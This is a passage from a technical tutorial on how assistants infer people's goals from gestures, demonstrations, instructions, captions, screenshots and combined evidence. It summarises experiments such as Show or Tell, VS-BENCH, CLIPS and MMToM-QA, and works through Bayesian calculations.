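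Pointing lets a person pick out an object without describing it, as when they say only "that one." But a person who points at a blue mug could mean that mug or any mug. Unlike most glances, pointing is meant for the observer, so the observer can consider why the person chose that gesture, as a pragmatic listener does with words.

### Showing and doing

The same question arises for ordinary actions when people know that someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) give the example of cooking a chicken. A cook who is only making dinner works efficiently, but one teaching a beginner makes sure the beginner sees them wash their hands after touching the raw meat.

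Their model of a teacher builds on inverse planning:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

Here $j$ is a path and $R$ is the reward function, which gives the value of each outcome. $P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j)$ is the probability that an observer using inverse planning would assign to the true rewards after seeing the path. The teacher favours paths that lead this observer to the true rewards, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly. The speaker in the rational speech act framework follows the same equation when all words take equal effort.

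Ho and colleagues tested whether people act differently when showing a goal than when only pursuing it, in two experiments with 60 recruits each. In one, people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others earned it according to how well a partner did after seeing their moves. If the right goal is up and to the right of the start and another is at the lower right, going up first and going right first are equally short, but only going up first rules out the lower goal. In three trials per goal, people who were showing took the more revealing route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for people who were only doing the task. The people who were showing did this even though reaching the goal would have identified it anyway.

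The other experiment asked people to cross a grid of coloured tiles, where each of three colours was either safe or lost them points. People who were doing the task took efficient routes, while people who were showing it walked over several safe colours and sometimes stepped back and forth between them. The showing group returned to earlier tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the doing group, yet both groups won similar numbers of points. A standard algorithm for inferring rewards from behaviour came closer to the true rewards when it learned from the showing group, even though it did not account for teaching.

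Observers can also learn more from a demonstration when they know it is meant to teach them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, played 464 of the coloured-tile paths to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. Half of them read that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to teach them. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) reports the same experiment in more detail. Both papers describe accuracy as 1.5 times higher for paths from people who were showing, and 1.14 times higher for observers who were told their partner was teaching. These figures come from logistic regressions, so they multiply the odds of a correct answer rather than the accuracy itself. Starting from 75% correct, the first would raise accuracy to about 82% and the second to about 77%.

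The benefit of knowing was therefore small and only just reached statistical significance. This may be because, in the model, a teacher chooses paths that will make sense even to an observer who doesn't know they are meant to teach, so that observer already learns most of the lesson. Knowing about the teaching also raised people's confidence by 3.6 points out of 100, slightly more than better demonstrations did, but it improved their answers much less.

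An assistant in a kitchen will mostly watch people who are simply doing tasks, so results from deliberate demonstrations probably overstate what it can learn about their goals.

### Showing compared with telling

A person who wants to teach can also explain in words. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) compared showing with telling in a game much like the one with chat feedback described earlier. Each level had twenty objects in clusters of five, and the learner had eight seconds, which was only enough time to visit one cluster. Circles gained points, squares lost points and triangles were worth nothing. Colour determined how many points a circle gained or a square lost. For half the players, the best objects were pink circles, worth 8 to 10 points each.

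After each of the ten levels, the teacher either typed messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. The replay did not count towards anyone's score, so a teacher could collect a worthless object as a demonstration. Learners saw the objects' colours and shapes but not their values. All teachers saw the values and the learner's movements, but only some also saw the colours and shapes.

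Sumers and colleagues analysed 164 pairs, with between 36 and 47 in each condition. The learners' average final scores were:

| Teaching method | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

Another 55 people who played alone with the learner's screen also averaged 59, so learners did no better on average with chat from a teacher who couldn't see the colours and shapes than with no teacher. Another 56 who could see the values averaged 168 out of a possible 186. The apparent rise from 98 to 105 for demonstrations is well within the variation between pairs.

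The collapse came from how the teachers worded their messages. Teachers who shared the learner's view wrote general rules such as "pink is high positive", and about 24% of their words were colours or shapes. The other teachers had to refer to places and past events, as in "top left corner is the best". Rather like pointing, their messages identified an object or a cluster on a level that was already over, but the next level had a new layout. Demonstrations avoided the problem because a teacher could steer towards high numbers while the learner saw the robot collecting pink circles, and neither needed to know what the other saw.

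When the view was shared, chat and demonstration produced almost the same score but taught different things. Sumers and colleagues used each learner's choices on the last three levels to estimate what that learner valued. Learners who had watched demonstrations gave more weight to circles in general, a correct but rough rule. Only learners who had received chat from a teacher with the full view gave the right weight to the combination of pink and circle. Those teachers tended to mention the best objects right away, but to say only late in the game, or never, that triangles were worthless.

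The demonstrations could perhaps have been better. Most teachers played for the highest score, and their play did not differ significantly from the play of people who could see the values and were playing alone. In the terms of the earlier experiments, this was more like doing the task than showing someone how to do it. The eight-second limit may have left the teachers little time to do anything else.

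An assistant learning from a person is in the same position as the learner in the experiment. If it reads a list of objects while the person looks at the counter, the person may describe the objects by features the list leaves out. The experiment suggests that this mismatch harms explanations more than demonstrations, provided the assistant can follow the demonstration. The experiment didn't test learners who had a poor view of what the teacher was doing.

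### Whether language wins on harder tasks

Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, studied a different condition, the difficulty of the lesson. Instead of using human participants, they trained pairs of neural networks from scratch as teacher and student. The teacher received the value of every colour and shape. In one version, it sent the student ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80, whose meanings the pair had to develop in training. In the other, it sent two examples of good choices. The student then had to choose the best of three objects.

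Yu and colleagues made the task harder by increasing the number of colours and shapes. With three of each, demonstration worked better on value assignments that weren't in the networks' training data. With four or more of each, language did better, mainly because demonstration got worse. The number of possible sets of three objects rises from 84 in the easiest version to 7,140 in the hardest, so two examples cover a much smaller share of them, while a message that means roughly "red is good" still applies to them all.

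Training may partly explain why demonstration did better in the easiest version. Three colours and three shapes allow only 36 assignments of values, and the networks trained on 80% of them. The language pairs did as well as the demonstration pairs on those assignments but worse on the rest, which suggests that the language pairs had memorised messages without learning a general code. People who already speak a language wouldn't have this problem.

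In both studies, demonstrations give the learner particular cases to generalise from, while language can state the generalisation itself. Their scores are also compatible. People did about equally well with both methods in the human game, which had four colours and three shapes. That places it between the version of the network game that favoured demonstration and the first one that favoured language. The games differ too much for this to count as confirmation, but Yu and colleagues also cite later human experiments in which language was the better way to teach difficult tasks.

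The two studies do not agree on one condition under which language teaches better than demonstration, because each varied something the other held fixed. Yu and colleagues' networks always had the same colours and shapes to refer to, so the results can't show whether language would keep its lead without them. Yu and colleagues did weaken the teacher by training it on fewer value assignments, and teaching by language held up better. With only 5% of the assignments, students taught by demonstration fell to chance, while those taught by language stayed well above it. In the human game, the teachers knew the values perfectly but failed because they couldn't connect them to anything on the learner's screen. Teaching by language thus appears to work when the teacher has seen few examples, but not when the teacher and learner lack common reference points.

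Together, the results suggest that language works better when the lesson is complex or general and both parties can refer to the same features, while demonstration works better when the lesson is simple or the parties see different things. Sumers and colleagues propose using both, first demonstrating the general behaviour, then giving specific corrections in words, although their experiment did not test this combination.

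## Learning the surroundings from descriptions or from images

Inverse planning requires the state of the surroundings as well as the person's actions. The examples so far assumed that the observer knew where everything was, but a real assistant has to get this information from text or images, which may be wrong or incomplete. In the kettle and fridge example, the person took two steps forwards and two to the right, which gave the fridge a 95% probability of being the goal. If the assistant had mixed up the positions of the two appliances, it would swap the likelihoods of the two goals, and the same four steps would make it 95% sure that the person wanted the kettle. Further steps towards the fridge would make it even more sure of the kettle.

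The assistant can limit the damage by allowing for error in the state. If it gives the correct layout a probability of 80% and the reversed one 20%, the fridge has a probability of 77% after the four steps. But most descriptions come without these probabilities, so the assistant has to estimate how far to trust each one.

### What each kind of input keeps and loses

A simulator, the software that runs a virtual world, stores the position of every object and can print it as text. *BALROG*, a 2024 test of models on games by Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, uses text like this. One description begins "a wall 5 steps ahead", which gives the model a distance it would have to judge for itself from a picture. Simulator text doesn't invent objects, but it leaves out anything the programmers didn't provide for, such as a hesitant movement or a half-full mug.

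A description can also include too much. Listing the contents of a closed cupboard helps an assistant fetch a mug, but it makes perspective leakage more likely, because the person may not know what is in there.

Captions can omit objects that matter for the task or include objects that aren't there. In *VIPER*, Aissi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built a household agent in which a VLM captions each camera image and a language model chooses an action from the caption, the task and the agent's past actions. The VLM always receives the same prompt, "Describe in detail the image", which doesn't specify which objects matter for the task. In one failure, the task required an egg, but the caption mentioned an apple and no egg, and the agent chose the apple.

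A caption may leave out details that matter, and an assistant can't easily ask for them because it doesn't know which details are relevant until it has some idea of the person's goal. Suppose there are eggs on the counter and the person fills a pan with water. If the caption doesn't mention the eggs, boiling an egg will seem less likely than it should. If the assistant also uses the caption to list candidate goals, it may leave that goal out.

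Structured lists are more regular than captions. A scene graph, for example, might record that the milk is inside the fridge and the fridge is closed, in a form that planning software can use directly, but it leaves out any relationship that its format doesn't cover. A graph from a simulator is exact, but one that a vision model builds from images can omit or invent details, just as a caption can. Web pages and applications often provide a similar list called an *accessibility tree*, which gives the label and type of each button, link and text field. Its original purpose is to let screen readers describe the page to blind users.

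An image records the appearance and layout of whatever the camera can see, including details that nobody thought to list. It contains no invented details, though the model that interprets it may add some. If the camera is close to the person's viewpoint, the image also shows roughly what they can see, which is evidence about their beliefs.

### Why comparing text with images is often unfair

ALFWorld is a widely used simulator of household tasks, such as heating an apple and putting it on the countertop. It provides both images and text for its scenes. Aissi and colleagues point out that the text includes objects that are not visible in the image. It also gives each object an identifier, shows how many objects there are and links the identifiers to the available actions. An agent that reads the text therefore has more information than one that sees the image, so a higher score for the text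 agent doesn't show that text is the better format.

In the scores Aissi and colleagues collected, the agent that used text did better than those that used images. Reflexion, a language-model agent that read the text, completed 91% of the tasks. VIPER completed 75% from images, and RL4VLM, an earlier agent that also used images, completed 21%. The gap between Reflexion and VIPER was widest on tasks involving two objects, where Reflexion completed 88% and VIPER 53%. Aissi and colleagues attribute this to the identifiers and object counts in the text, which the images can't supply.

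Missing information can't be the whole explanation, however. ReAct, another agent that read the text, completed only 54% of all the tasks and 35% of those with two objects. EMMA, an agent that learned from both text and images but saw only images in the test, completed 82% of all the tasks, so the images must contain enough information for most of them, at least for an agent that can move around and look again. RL4VLM's low score probably had other causes. Aissi and colleagues suggest that it scored low because it could write actions that weren't available and because its prompt left out its past actions. Many of the scores came from earlier papers, so the agents differ in much more than their input.

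A more controlled test in VIPER changed one model at a time. Replacing the captioning model with one about 36 times larger changed the success rate by only 2 percentage points, while replacing the language model with a smaller one lowered it from 72% to 57%. Agents that received the image directly did about as well as captioning agents of similar size. In these tasks, the choice of captioning model mattered less than the language model's ability to use the caption.

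### Missing information or failure to extract it

When a model does badly with images, the information may be missing from the image, or the model may have failed to extract it. If the mugs are in a closed cupboard, a better vision model won't help, and the assistant has to open the door or ask. If a mug is in plain view and the model fails to detect it, a better model might help, but another camera may not.

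Comparing images with ordinary simulator text can't separate the two explanations, because both the information and the format change. A fair test replaces the image with text that describes only what the image shows. If the model then does better, it had failed to extract something from the image. If it still does badly, either it has trouble reasoning about the scene or the image lacked the necessary information. Testing people on the same images helps to check whether the information was there, since it must have been if they succeed.

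Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VS-BENCH*, came close to running both tests. They evaluated VLMs on ten games for several players and, in three of them, replaced the images with corresponding text descriptions. One task was to predict another player's next move, which is close to goal inference. In Monster Hunt, for example, the other player was usually a program with a simple strategy, such as always walking towards the nearest apple. Averaged over the 17 models and settings in their results, the predictions were correct this often:

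| Game | Text only | With images | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi (cooperative card game) | 33.5% | 30.5% | 8.8% |
| Breakthrough (board game) | 21.6% | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Monster Hunt (video game) | 42.8% | 35.6% | 29.3% |

The models scored higher with text than with images in 38 of the 51 individual comparisons. Xu and colleagues argue that the models should do at least as well with images, which carry richer information, and conclude that they sometimes fail to extract it. This explanation seems right for Monster Hunt, but the average difference is small in the other two games. Accuracy was also low with text, so most of the errors would remain even if the models read the images perfectly.

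The effect of using images instead of text varied widely between models. In Monster Hunt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 55.0% with text to 35.8% with images, while that of OpenAI's o3 rose from 50.8% to 57.8%. But o3 played the game worse with images, scoring 24.0 compared with 45.3 with text, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the best strategy scores 100.

A separate test asked the models to identify basic elements of each scene, such as the positions of objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.5% of them right in Breakthrough, where images barely lowered its predictions, and 73.0% in Monster Hunt, where they lowered them most. Xu and colleagues describe the models' perception as strong. The best model, o3, got 84.9% right over all ten games. But if a likelihood used in goal inference depends on four elements, and the model identifies each one correctly 85% of the time, it gets all four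 right only about half the time, assuming the errors are independent.

Twenty-six people also played all ten games with the same observations as the models. They averaged 62.7 on the same scale, compared with 31.4 for o3, the best model. The observations therefore contained enough information for much better play, although people's advantage may have come from better strategy as well as better vision.

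The tests by Paglieri and colleagues kept the text and added an image to it. The added image can't remove any information, so if the score falls, the model must be handling the image badly. These were the average scores, as a percentage of full progress through the games:

| Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3 | 21.0 |
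| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0 | 25.8 |

The two columns may not cover the same games, because one of the six, TextWorld, has no images. This could explain why Gemini appears to do better with images. Google's software blocked the TextWorld prompts as unsafe, so Gemini scored zero on that game. If only the text average includes TextWorld, removing it would raise Gemini's text score to 25.2, almost the same as its score with images. The same correction would probably make GPT-4o's fall smaller, because GPT-4o was one of the two best models on TextWorld. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that models trained mainly on natural images have trouble with the grids in these games. All of these models date from 2024, so the table shows an early weakness and is not a guide to current performance.

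A model that fails to extract information from an image may also fail to learn. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) created *Gym-V*, a collection of 179 visual tasks for training and testing models. In one experiment, they trained models on two puzzles and two games by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions. Some models saw only the image, and others also saw a caption describing it. The captions improved learning in all four tasks. In a puzzle about finding the longest path, the model without captions made little progress, while the one with captions soon came close to the highest possible reward. Both models saw the image, so if the caption only restated what was in it, the model without captions did worse because it had trouble extracting that information.

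Scores from models without extra training also suggest that the images contained enough information. On visual problems about graphs (networks of points and lines), Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.5 out of 100, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller and older model, scored 13.5. Missing information can't explain the low score if another model could find the answers in the same kind of image. But the low score could reflect weaker reasoning as well as weaker vision, so the experiment with captions is more informative than this comparison.

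### Screenshots and page text

Agents that operate a computer for someone can also look at a screenshot, read the page as text, or do both. *SCUBA* (2025), which tests agents on the business software Salesforce, includes a sample of page text formatted as a numbered list. One entry is a button labelled "3 Notifications", so the model doesn't have to find the number in an image. But several entries say only "Expand". On the screen, the position of each one would probably show what it expands.

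A screenshot can also leave out information. *Tactile* (2026) points out that it can show the word "Send" without showing whether the word belongs to an enabled button. Suppose a person clicks "Send" three times. If the button is enabled, they may want to send three messages. If it is disabled, they are probably trying to send one and need help finding out what is wrong. An assistant that doesn't know whether the button is enabled can't choose between these goals from the clicks alone.

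Accessibility trees often record whether a button is enabled, but they can be incomplete or absent. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of agents on several operating systems, therefore uses screenshots for its main experiments, since every platform provides them. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that generating a tree also takes time, especially in applications with many controls, and that the tree can add thousands of tokens (short pieces of text) to the model's input at every step.

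There is little direct evidence on which input leads to more success. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) mainly studies whether malicious text on a page can divert an agent, but it also compares inputs on one calendar site. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 13 of 104 ordinary tasks (12.5%) with the accessibility tree alone and 9 of 105 (8.6%) with screenshots added. The difference is not statistically significant, and with so few successes the test could have detected only a large effect. The comparison did not include screenshots alone, so it can't show whether they could replace the tree.

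The two inputs can fill each other's gaps. The system in *Tactile* uses accessibility data where it exists, then text recognised in the screenshot, then the image itself for anything that remains. The screenshot also helps an assistant infer a person's goal because it shows what the person could see. The accessibility tree can include hidden elements, as *OSWorld-Human* notes, so an assistant with only the tree might conclude that the person had rejected a menu option they never saw.

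## Combining words and actions

Words and actions can also each help distinguish between goals that the other leaves ambiguous. Suppose an assistant considers four goals equally likely: tea with milk, black coffee, cereal with milk, and toast. The person fills the kettle and says, "Pass the milk." The table shows how likely each observation is under each goal, and the posterior probability of each goal after both observations.

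| Goal | Filling the kettle | "Pass the milk" | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea with milk | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Black coffee | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Cereal with milk | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Toast | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The goals start out equally likely and each column of likelihoods happens to add up to 1, so the posteriors after a single observation equal the likelihoods. An assistant that only saw the kettle would give tea and coffee 0.45 each, and one that only heard the request would give tea and cereal 0.45 each. Either way, entropy falls from 2 bits to about 1.47. An assistant with both observations multiplies the two likelihoods for each goal, then divides by the sum of the four products, which is 0.25. Tea's product is 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, so its probability rises to 0.81, and entropy falls to about 0.94 bits.

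Each observation removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty on its own, and together they remove exactly twice that. The gains add up because the kettle is evidence only about whether the person wants hot water, and the request is evidence only about whether they want milk. For most pairs of observations, the gains don't simply add up. If both bear on the same question, the second usually adds less than it would alone, but it can also add more, as when a person says "that one" and then points.

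### Counting one fact twice

Now suppose the person fills the kettle and says, "I'm filling the kettle." To an assistant without a camera, the sentence would be as informative as seeing the action, with the same likelihoods of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. If an assistant with a camera multiplies the two sets of likelihoods as before, it gets 0.494 each for tea and coffee and 0.006 each for cereal and toast. The odds that the person wants a hot drink rise from 9:1 to 81:1, and entropy falls from 1.47 bits to 1.10, although the assistant has learned nothing new from the sentence.

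The correct likelihood for an action $a$ and an utterance $u$ together is

$$P(a, u \mid g) = P(a \mid g)\,P(u \mid a, g)$$

The last term is the probability of the words given the goal and the action. Perhaps one person in ten who fills a kettle mentions it, whatever they want the water for. The term is then 0.1 for every goal, so it cancels when the assistant divides by the total, and the posteriors stay at 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05.

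Multiplying $P(a \mid g)$ by $P(u \mid g)$ is correct only if the action and the words are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the goal is known, the action gives no further information about the words. This is roughly true of the request for milk if the person is standing at the sink, but not if they are already walking to the fridge. Both actions are plausible for someone who wants tea, but people seldom ask for milk they are fetching themselves.

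An announcement can still carry some information of its own. A person making tea for two may be more likely to mention the kettle than someone making one cup, and an assistant should use that difference, though it is much weaker evidence than a second kettle would be.

The same error can occur without speech. If an assistant receives a caption and a list of objects made from the same camera image, their agreement is not independent confirmation, because one misreading of the image could put the same mistake in both.

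### Treating every channel as a choice

Jeon and colleagues, who score words, pushes on a robot's arm and presses of the off switch in the same way, call each of them a *reward-rational choice* and give it this probability:

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

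This is the Boltzmann formula with two additions. $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options, and $c$ is the one the person picked. The *grounding function* $\psi$ translates an option into the path $\xi$ the robot then takes. The reward $r(\xi)$ measures how much the person values that path, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over paths if an option allows several.

With an off switch, the person can press it or do nothing. Pressing it stands for the robot staying where it is from then on, and doing nothing stands for the path the robot was already following. Criticism stands for what the person had expected the robot to do, and praise stands for what the robot did. For an instruction such as "Avoid the rug", the options are all the instructions the person might have given, and each one stands for every path that fits it. Pragmatic inference then follows from the formula. For example, a robot that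 never moves would obey "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so.

If the observations are conditionally independent given the reward, the assistant can multiply their likelihoods, and each channel can have its own $\beta$. The values of $\beta$ matter most when the channels disagree. Suppose someone says "tea" while reaching towards the coffee jar, and in each channel the option that matches the person's goal is better by one unit. With $\beta = 3$ for words and $\beta = 1$ for reaching, the words favour tea by 20 to 1 and the reach favours coffee by 2.7 to 1. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability of tea is now 0.88. If the assistant swapped the two values of $\beta$, it would instead give coffee a probability of 0.88.

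How a person chooses to give feedback may also be evidence of their goals. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who switches a robot off has also decided not to correct it by hand or in words, which suggests that switching it off suited their goals better. But this inference only works if the person knew that the robot would respond to a correction.

### When the assistant assumes the wrong options

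An assistant can misread a person's choice if it is wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts, but the shopper hasn't noticed it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

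The error can be large. As an invented example, suppose the robot thinks the shopper is equally likely to want flashy packaging or value for money, and each kind of shopper rates their preferred packet two units above the other. With $\beta = 1$ and both packets in the option set, a shopper who likes flashy packaging buys the flashy packet 88% of the time, and one who wants value buys it 12% of the time. Seeing the shopper buy the flashy packet therefore raises the robot's probability that they like flashy packaging from 50% to 88%. If the option set contains only the packet the shopper noticed, both kinds of shopper are certain to buy it, and the probability stays at 50%.

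Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in grids containing lava. A simulated person picked the best path from one set, and a robot interpreted the choice as if it came from a different set. In all five kinds of mismatch they tested, the median loss in performance was zero, probably because the robot's beliefs seldom shifted enough to change what it did. When both sets contained the best path, a robot whose set was too small tended to be overconfident, and one whose set was too large tended to be underconfident. The researchers proved that the effects of these two mistakes on performance cancel out on average if the mistakes are equally likely and the person would pick the same path from either set.

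Some cases were much worse than the average. The largest losses occurred when the robot's set included the best path but the person's did not, and each set had paths that the other lacked. In the worst case, the person picked the best path available to them, but the robot took it to be the worst of all the options and learned the opposite of what the person valued.

A robot can detect some of these errors. If the person does something outside the set of options it assumed they had, the robot has observed an event it considered impossible, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that it then fall back on a safe default behaviour. But the robot can't tell from the person's behaviour that they never considered an option it thinks they rejected. For example, an assistant that takes silence to mean "no help needed" makes this mistake with anyone who doesn't know it can hear.

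### CLIPS and the shared plan

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built an assistant that watches a person act and listens to their instructions. Their system, cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS), assumes that the person has a plan for both themselves and the assistant. For example, someone who wants tea might plan to fill the kettle while the assistant fetches the milk. CLIPS treats an instruction as a brief summary of part of that plan.

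For each candidate goal, a planner uses the Boltzmann formula to compute a *joint plan*, which gives the probability of each action by the person and the assistant in a given state. CLIPS simulates the next few steps of the plan and keeps the actions a person might mention, such as handing over a key, but not ordinary movement. It randomly selects some of these actions to form a *command* in a formal notation. A language model, prompted with examples of commands and matching sentences, then estimates the probability of the person's actual words given that command. Because one sentence could express several commands, CLIPS sums these estimates, weighting each by the command's probability under the plan.

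The belief update multiplies the evidence from each step:

$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(g, \pi) \prod_{t} P(u_t, d_t \mid s_t, \pi)\; P(a^h_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the joint plan and $s_t$ is the state at step $t$. The person's action is $a^h_t$, their words are $u_t$, and $d_t$ records whether they spoke. The formula assumes that words and actions are independent given the plan and the current state, which is more realistic than assuming independence given only the goal. For instance, once the person is holding the milk, the rest of the plan no longer includes asking for it.

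CLIPS can still count an intention twice. Its prompt includes the sentence "I'm getting the blue key, can you open the green door?" If a person says this and then picks up the blue key, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the announcement and the action as though they were separate evidence.

The formula does not use the assistant's own actions as evidence, although the joint plan covers them. Suppose the assistant is standing still while the person fills the kettle. Its plan for tea with milk has it moving towards the fridge 90% of the time, and its plan for black coffee has it waiting 90% of the time. If it counted its own stillness as evidence, one step of waiting would lower the probability of tea from 50% to 10%, and a second would lower it to about 1%, so the assistant would conclude that the person didn't need milk because it hadn't fetched any.

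Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that earlier models of cooperation mistakenly treated the assistant's own actions as evidence of the person's goal. The assistant chose those actions without knowing the goal, so they can't reveal what the person wants. They still change the state, however, and the person's response to that change is legitimate evidence. An outside observer can learn from both parties' actions, provided both are following the shared plan.

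### What each channel added in CLIPS

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a gridworld, a map divided into squares, and 25 in VirtualHome, a household simulator. In the gridworld, the person wanted one of four coloured gems, often behind locked doors, and the assistant could help by fetching keys or opening doors. In one problem, the person asks for a red key when there are three on the map. The request could refer to any of them, but the person's movements help show which gem they want, and therefore which key they need. In VirtualHome, there were 6 to 12 possible goals, such as setting a table or getting ingredients ready.

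The researchers also ran versions of CLIPS that used only the words or only the actions. These are the average probabilities that each version gave to the true goal:

| Evidence | Gridworld | VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The actions alone were barely informative in the gridworld, raising the probability only slightly above the 0.25 that each gem would have with no evidence. Adding them to the words raised the probability by 0.19, mostly because the words had already made it higher. As ratios, the two gains are similar, at about 1.2 without the words and 1.3 with them. In the kitchen example, too, the kettle raises the probability of tea by 0.20 on its own and by 0.36 after the request, although it removes 0.53 bits both times.

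The advantage of combining words and actions also depends on how the researchers designed the problems. They varied how much each revealed, and they allowed the person only one instruction in each gridworld problem because more would have made inference trivial. If people can keep talking, words alone may be enough. VirtualHome had more goals, so the researchers could include ten problems with several instructions, such as "Can you get the plates?" followed by "Bring the bowls too!" Combining words and actions still helped there.

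One hundred people also judged gridworld problems, and on average they gave the correct gem a probability of 0.67. CLIPS was slightly more accurate. Its goal probabilities correlated with people's at 0.93, compared with 0.74 for the words-only version and 0.15 for the actions-only version. Perfect accuracy was impossible because the evidence in some problems fitted several gems equally well.

GPT-4V, an early VLM, gave the true gem a probability of only 0.29. This result is dated, and the comparison was unfair because GPT-4V saw only the final frame of each animation, while the human participants watched the whole animation and CLIPS received every position and action in exact symbolic form.

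### How soon words help

The averages from CLIPS don't show when each channel is useful. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, measured this with 120 people who watched a person and a robot work together in the same kind of gridworld. Half of them read the person's instruction at the start and half did not. Each animation paused four or five times, including once before anyone had moved, and the viewers selected every gem they thought might be the goal. The researchers ran a model similar to CLIPS on the same 20 animations. The true gem received these average probabilities:

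| Observer | First pause | Middle pause | Last pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, without instruction | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, with instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, without instruction | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The instruction more than doubled people's accuracy at the start but made almost no difference by the end, when the team's actions had already made the goal clear. An assistant needs the information early, because it can't help much once the person is reaching for the gem.

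People who had read the instruction learned little from the actions between the first and middle pauses, probably because the early actions often just carried out the instruction. In one animation, the person says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" and the robot then collects the blue key and opens the door. Viewers who had not read the instruction had to watch these actions to learn that the person wanted the blue door unlocked.

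The instruction in that animation was informative partly because the person spoke at all. They could reach the green gem without help, so a request suggested that they wanted something else. In the model, a team communicates 95% of the time if its plan requires the robot to do something worth mentioning, and 5% of the time otherwise. Whatever its wording, a request therefore favours goals that require such help by 19 to 1. The wording then makes the red gem, which is closer to the red door, less likely, leaving the yellow and blue gems as the most likely goals.

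The model's probabilities correlated with people's at 0.97 with the instruction and 0.93 without it. Ying and colleagues also compared a model that ignored the instruction with people who had read it, and the correlation was still 0.87. The difference between 0.87 and 0.97 is therefore better evidence than the high correlations themselves that people combine words and actions in roughly the way the model does.

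### Merging video and text before inferring the goal

These gridworld models received an exact description of the scene. *MMToM-QA* introduces a method, Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models (BIP-ALM), that has to build the description from video and text. In the test scenes, a simulated person searches a home for an object, and the method must judge which of two statements about the person's goal or belief is more likely.

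One question asks whether Emily has been trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass. The text says that there is a cupcake in the microwave and none in the cabinets. The video shows her walking past a wine glass in plain view without taking it, which suggests that she isn't looking for one. At the end she may be heading towards the microwave, where she hasn't looked yet.

BIP-ALM converts video and text into the same symbols. A vision system turns each video frame into a scene graph. GPT-4 turns the text into statements such as "In(apple, fridge)" and actions such as "walk towards kitchen", and turns the question into two hypotheses, each with a goal and a belief. BIP-ALM combines the statements from both sources into one initial state. It then matches the actions in the text to those in the video, divides the video into one interval per action, and updates the state as the video goes on. Matching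 merges an action that appears in both inputs into one action with one likelihood, so it isn't counted twice.

The next step is inverse planning. Running a planner for every goal and belief would be slow in a home full of objects, so BIP-ALM uses a small language model to estimate the probability of each action. The model receives the state, a goal and the places where the person might think the object is. The researchers first trained it on records of simulated people whose goals and beliefs they knew. BIP-ALM then compares the two hypotheses:

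$$\frac{P(g_1, b_1 \mid \text{evidence})}{P(g_2, b_2 \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid g_1, b_1)\,P(b_1 \mid \hat{b}_{t-1}, s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid g_2, b_2)\,P(b_2 \mid \hat{b}_{t-1}, s_t)} \times \prod_{\tau < t} \frac{\pi(a_\tau \mid g_1, \hat{b}_\tau)}{\pi(a_\tau \mid g_2, \hat{b}_\tau)}$$

In this formula, $\pi(a \mid g, b)$ is the probability of action $a$ for someone with goal $g$ and belief $b$. The first fraction covers the latest action and how plausible each belief is, and the product covers the earlier actions. The question gives only the person's current belief, so BIP-ALM estimates the earlier beliefs, $\hat{b}$, by starting with every location equally likely and updating on what the person could see. If the first fraction is 4 and the product is 2, the first hypothesis is eight times as likely as the second, which gives it a probability of 0.89.

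Converting everything into symbols discards some of the evidence. A person walking towards a nearby cabinet may also be getting closer to the dishwasher. Their direction is evidence that they may want something from the dishwasher, but BIP-ALM records only that they are walking towards the cabinet. It also can't fill in objects that are missing from the video, and its language model sometimes misjudges how likely an action is.

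### Replacing symbols with sentences

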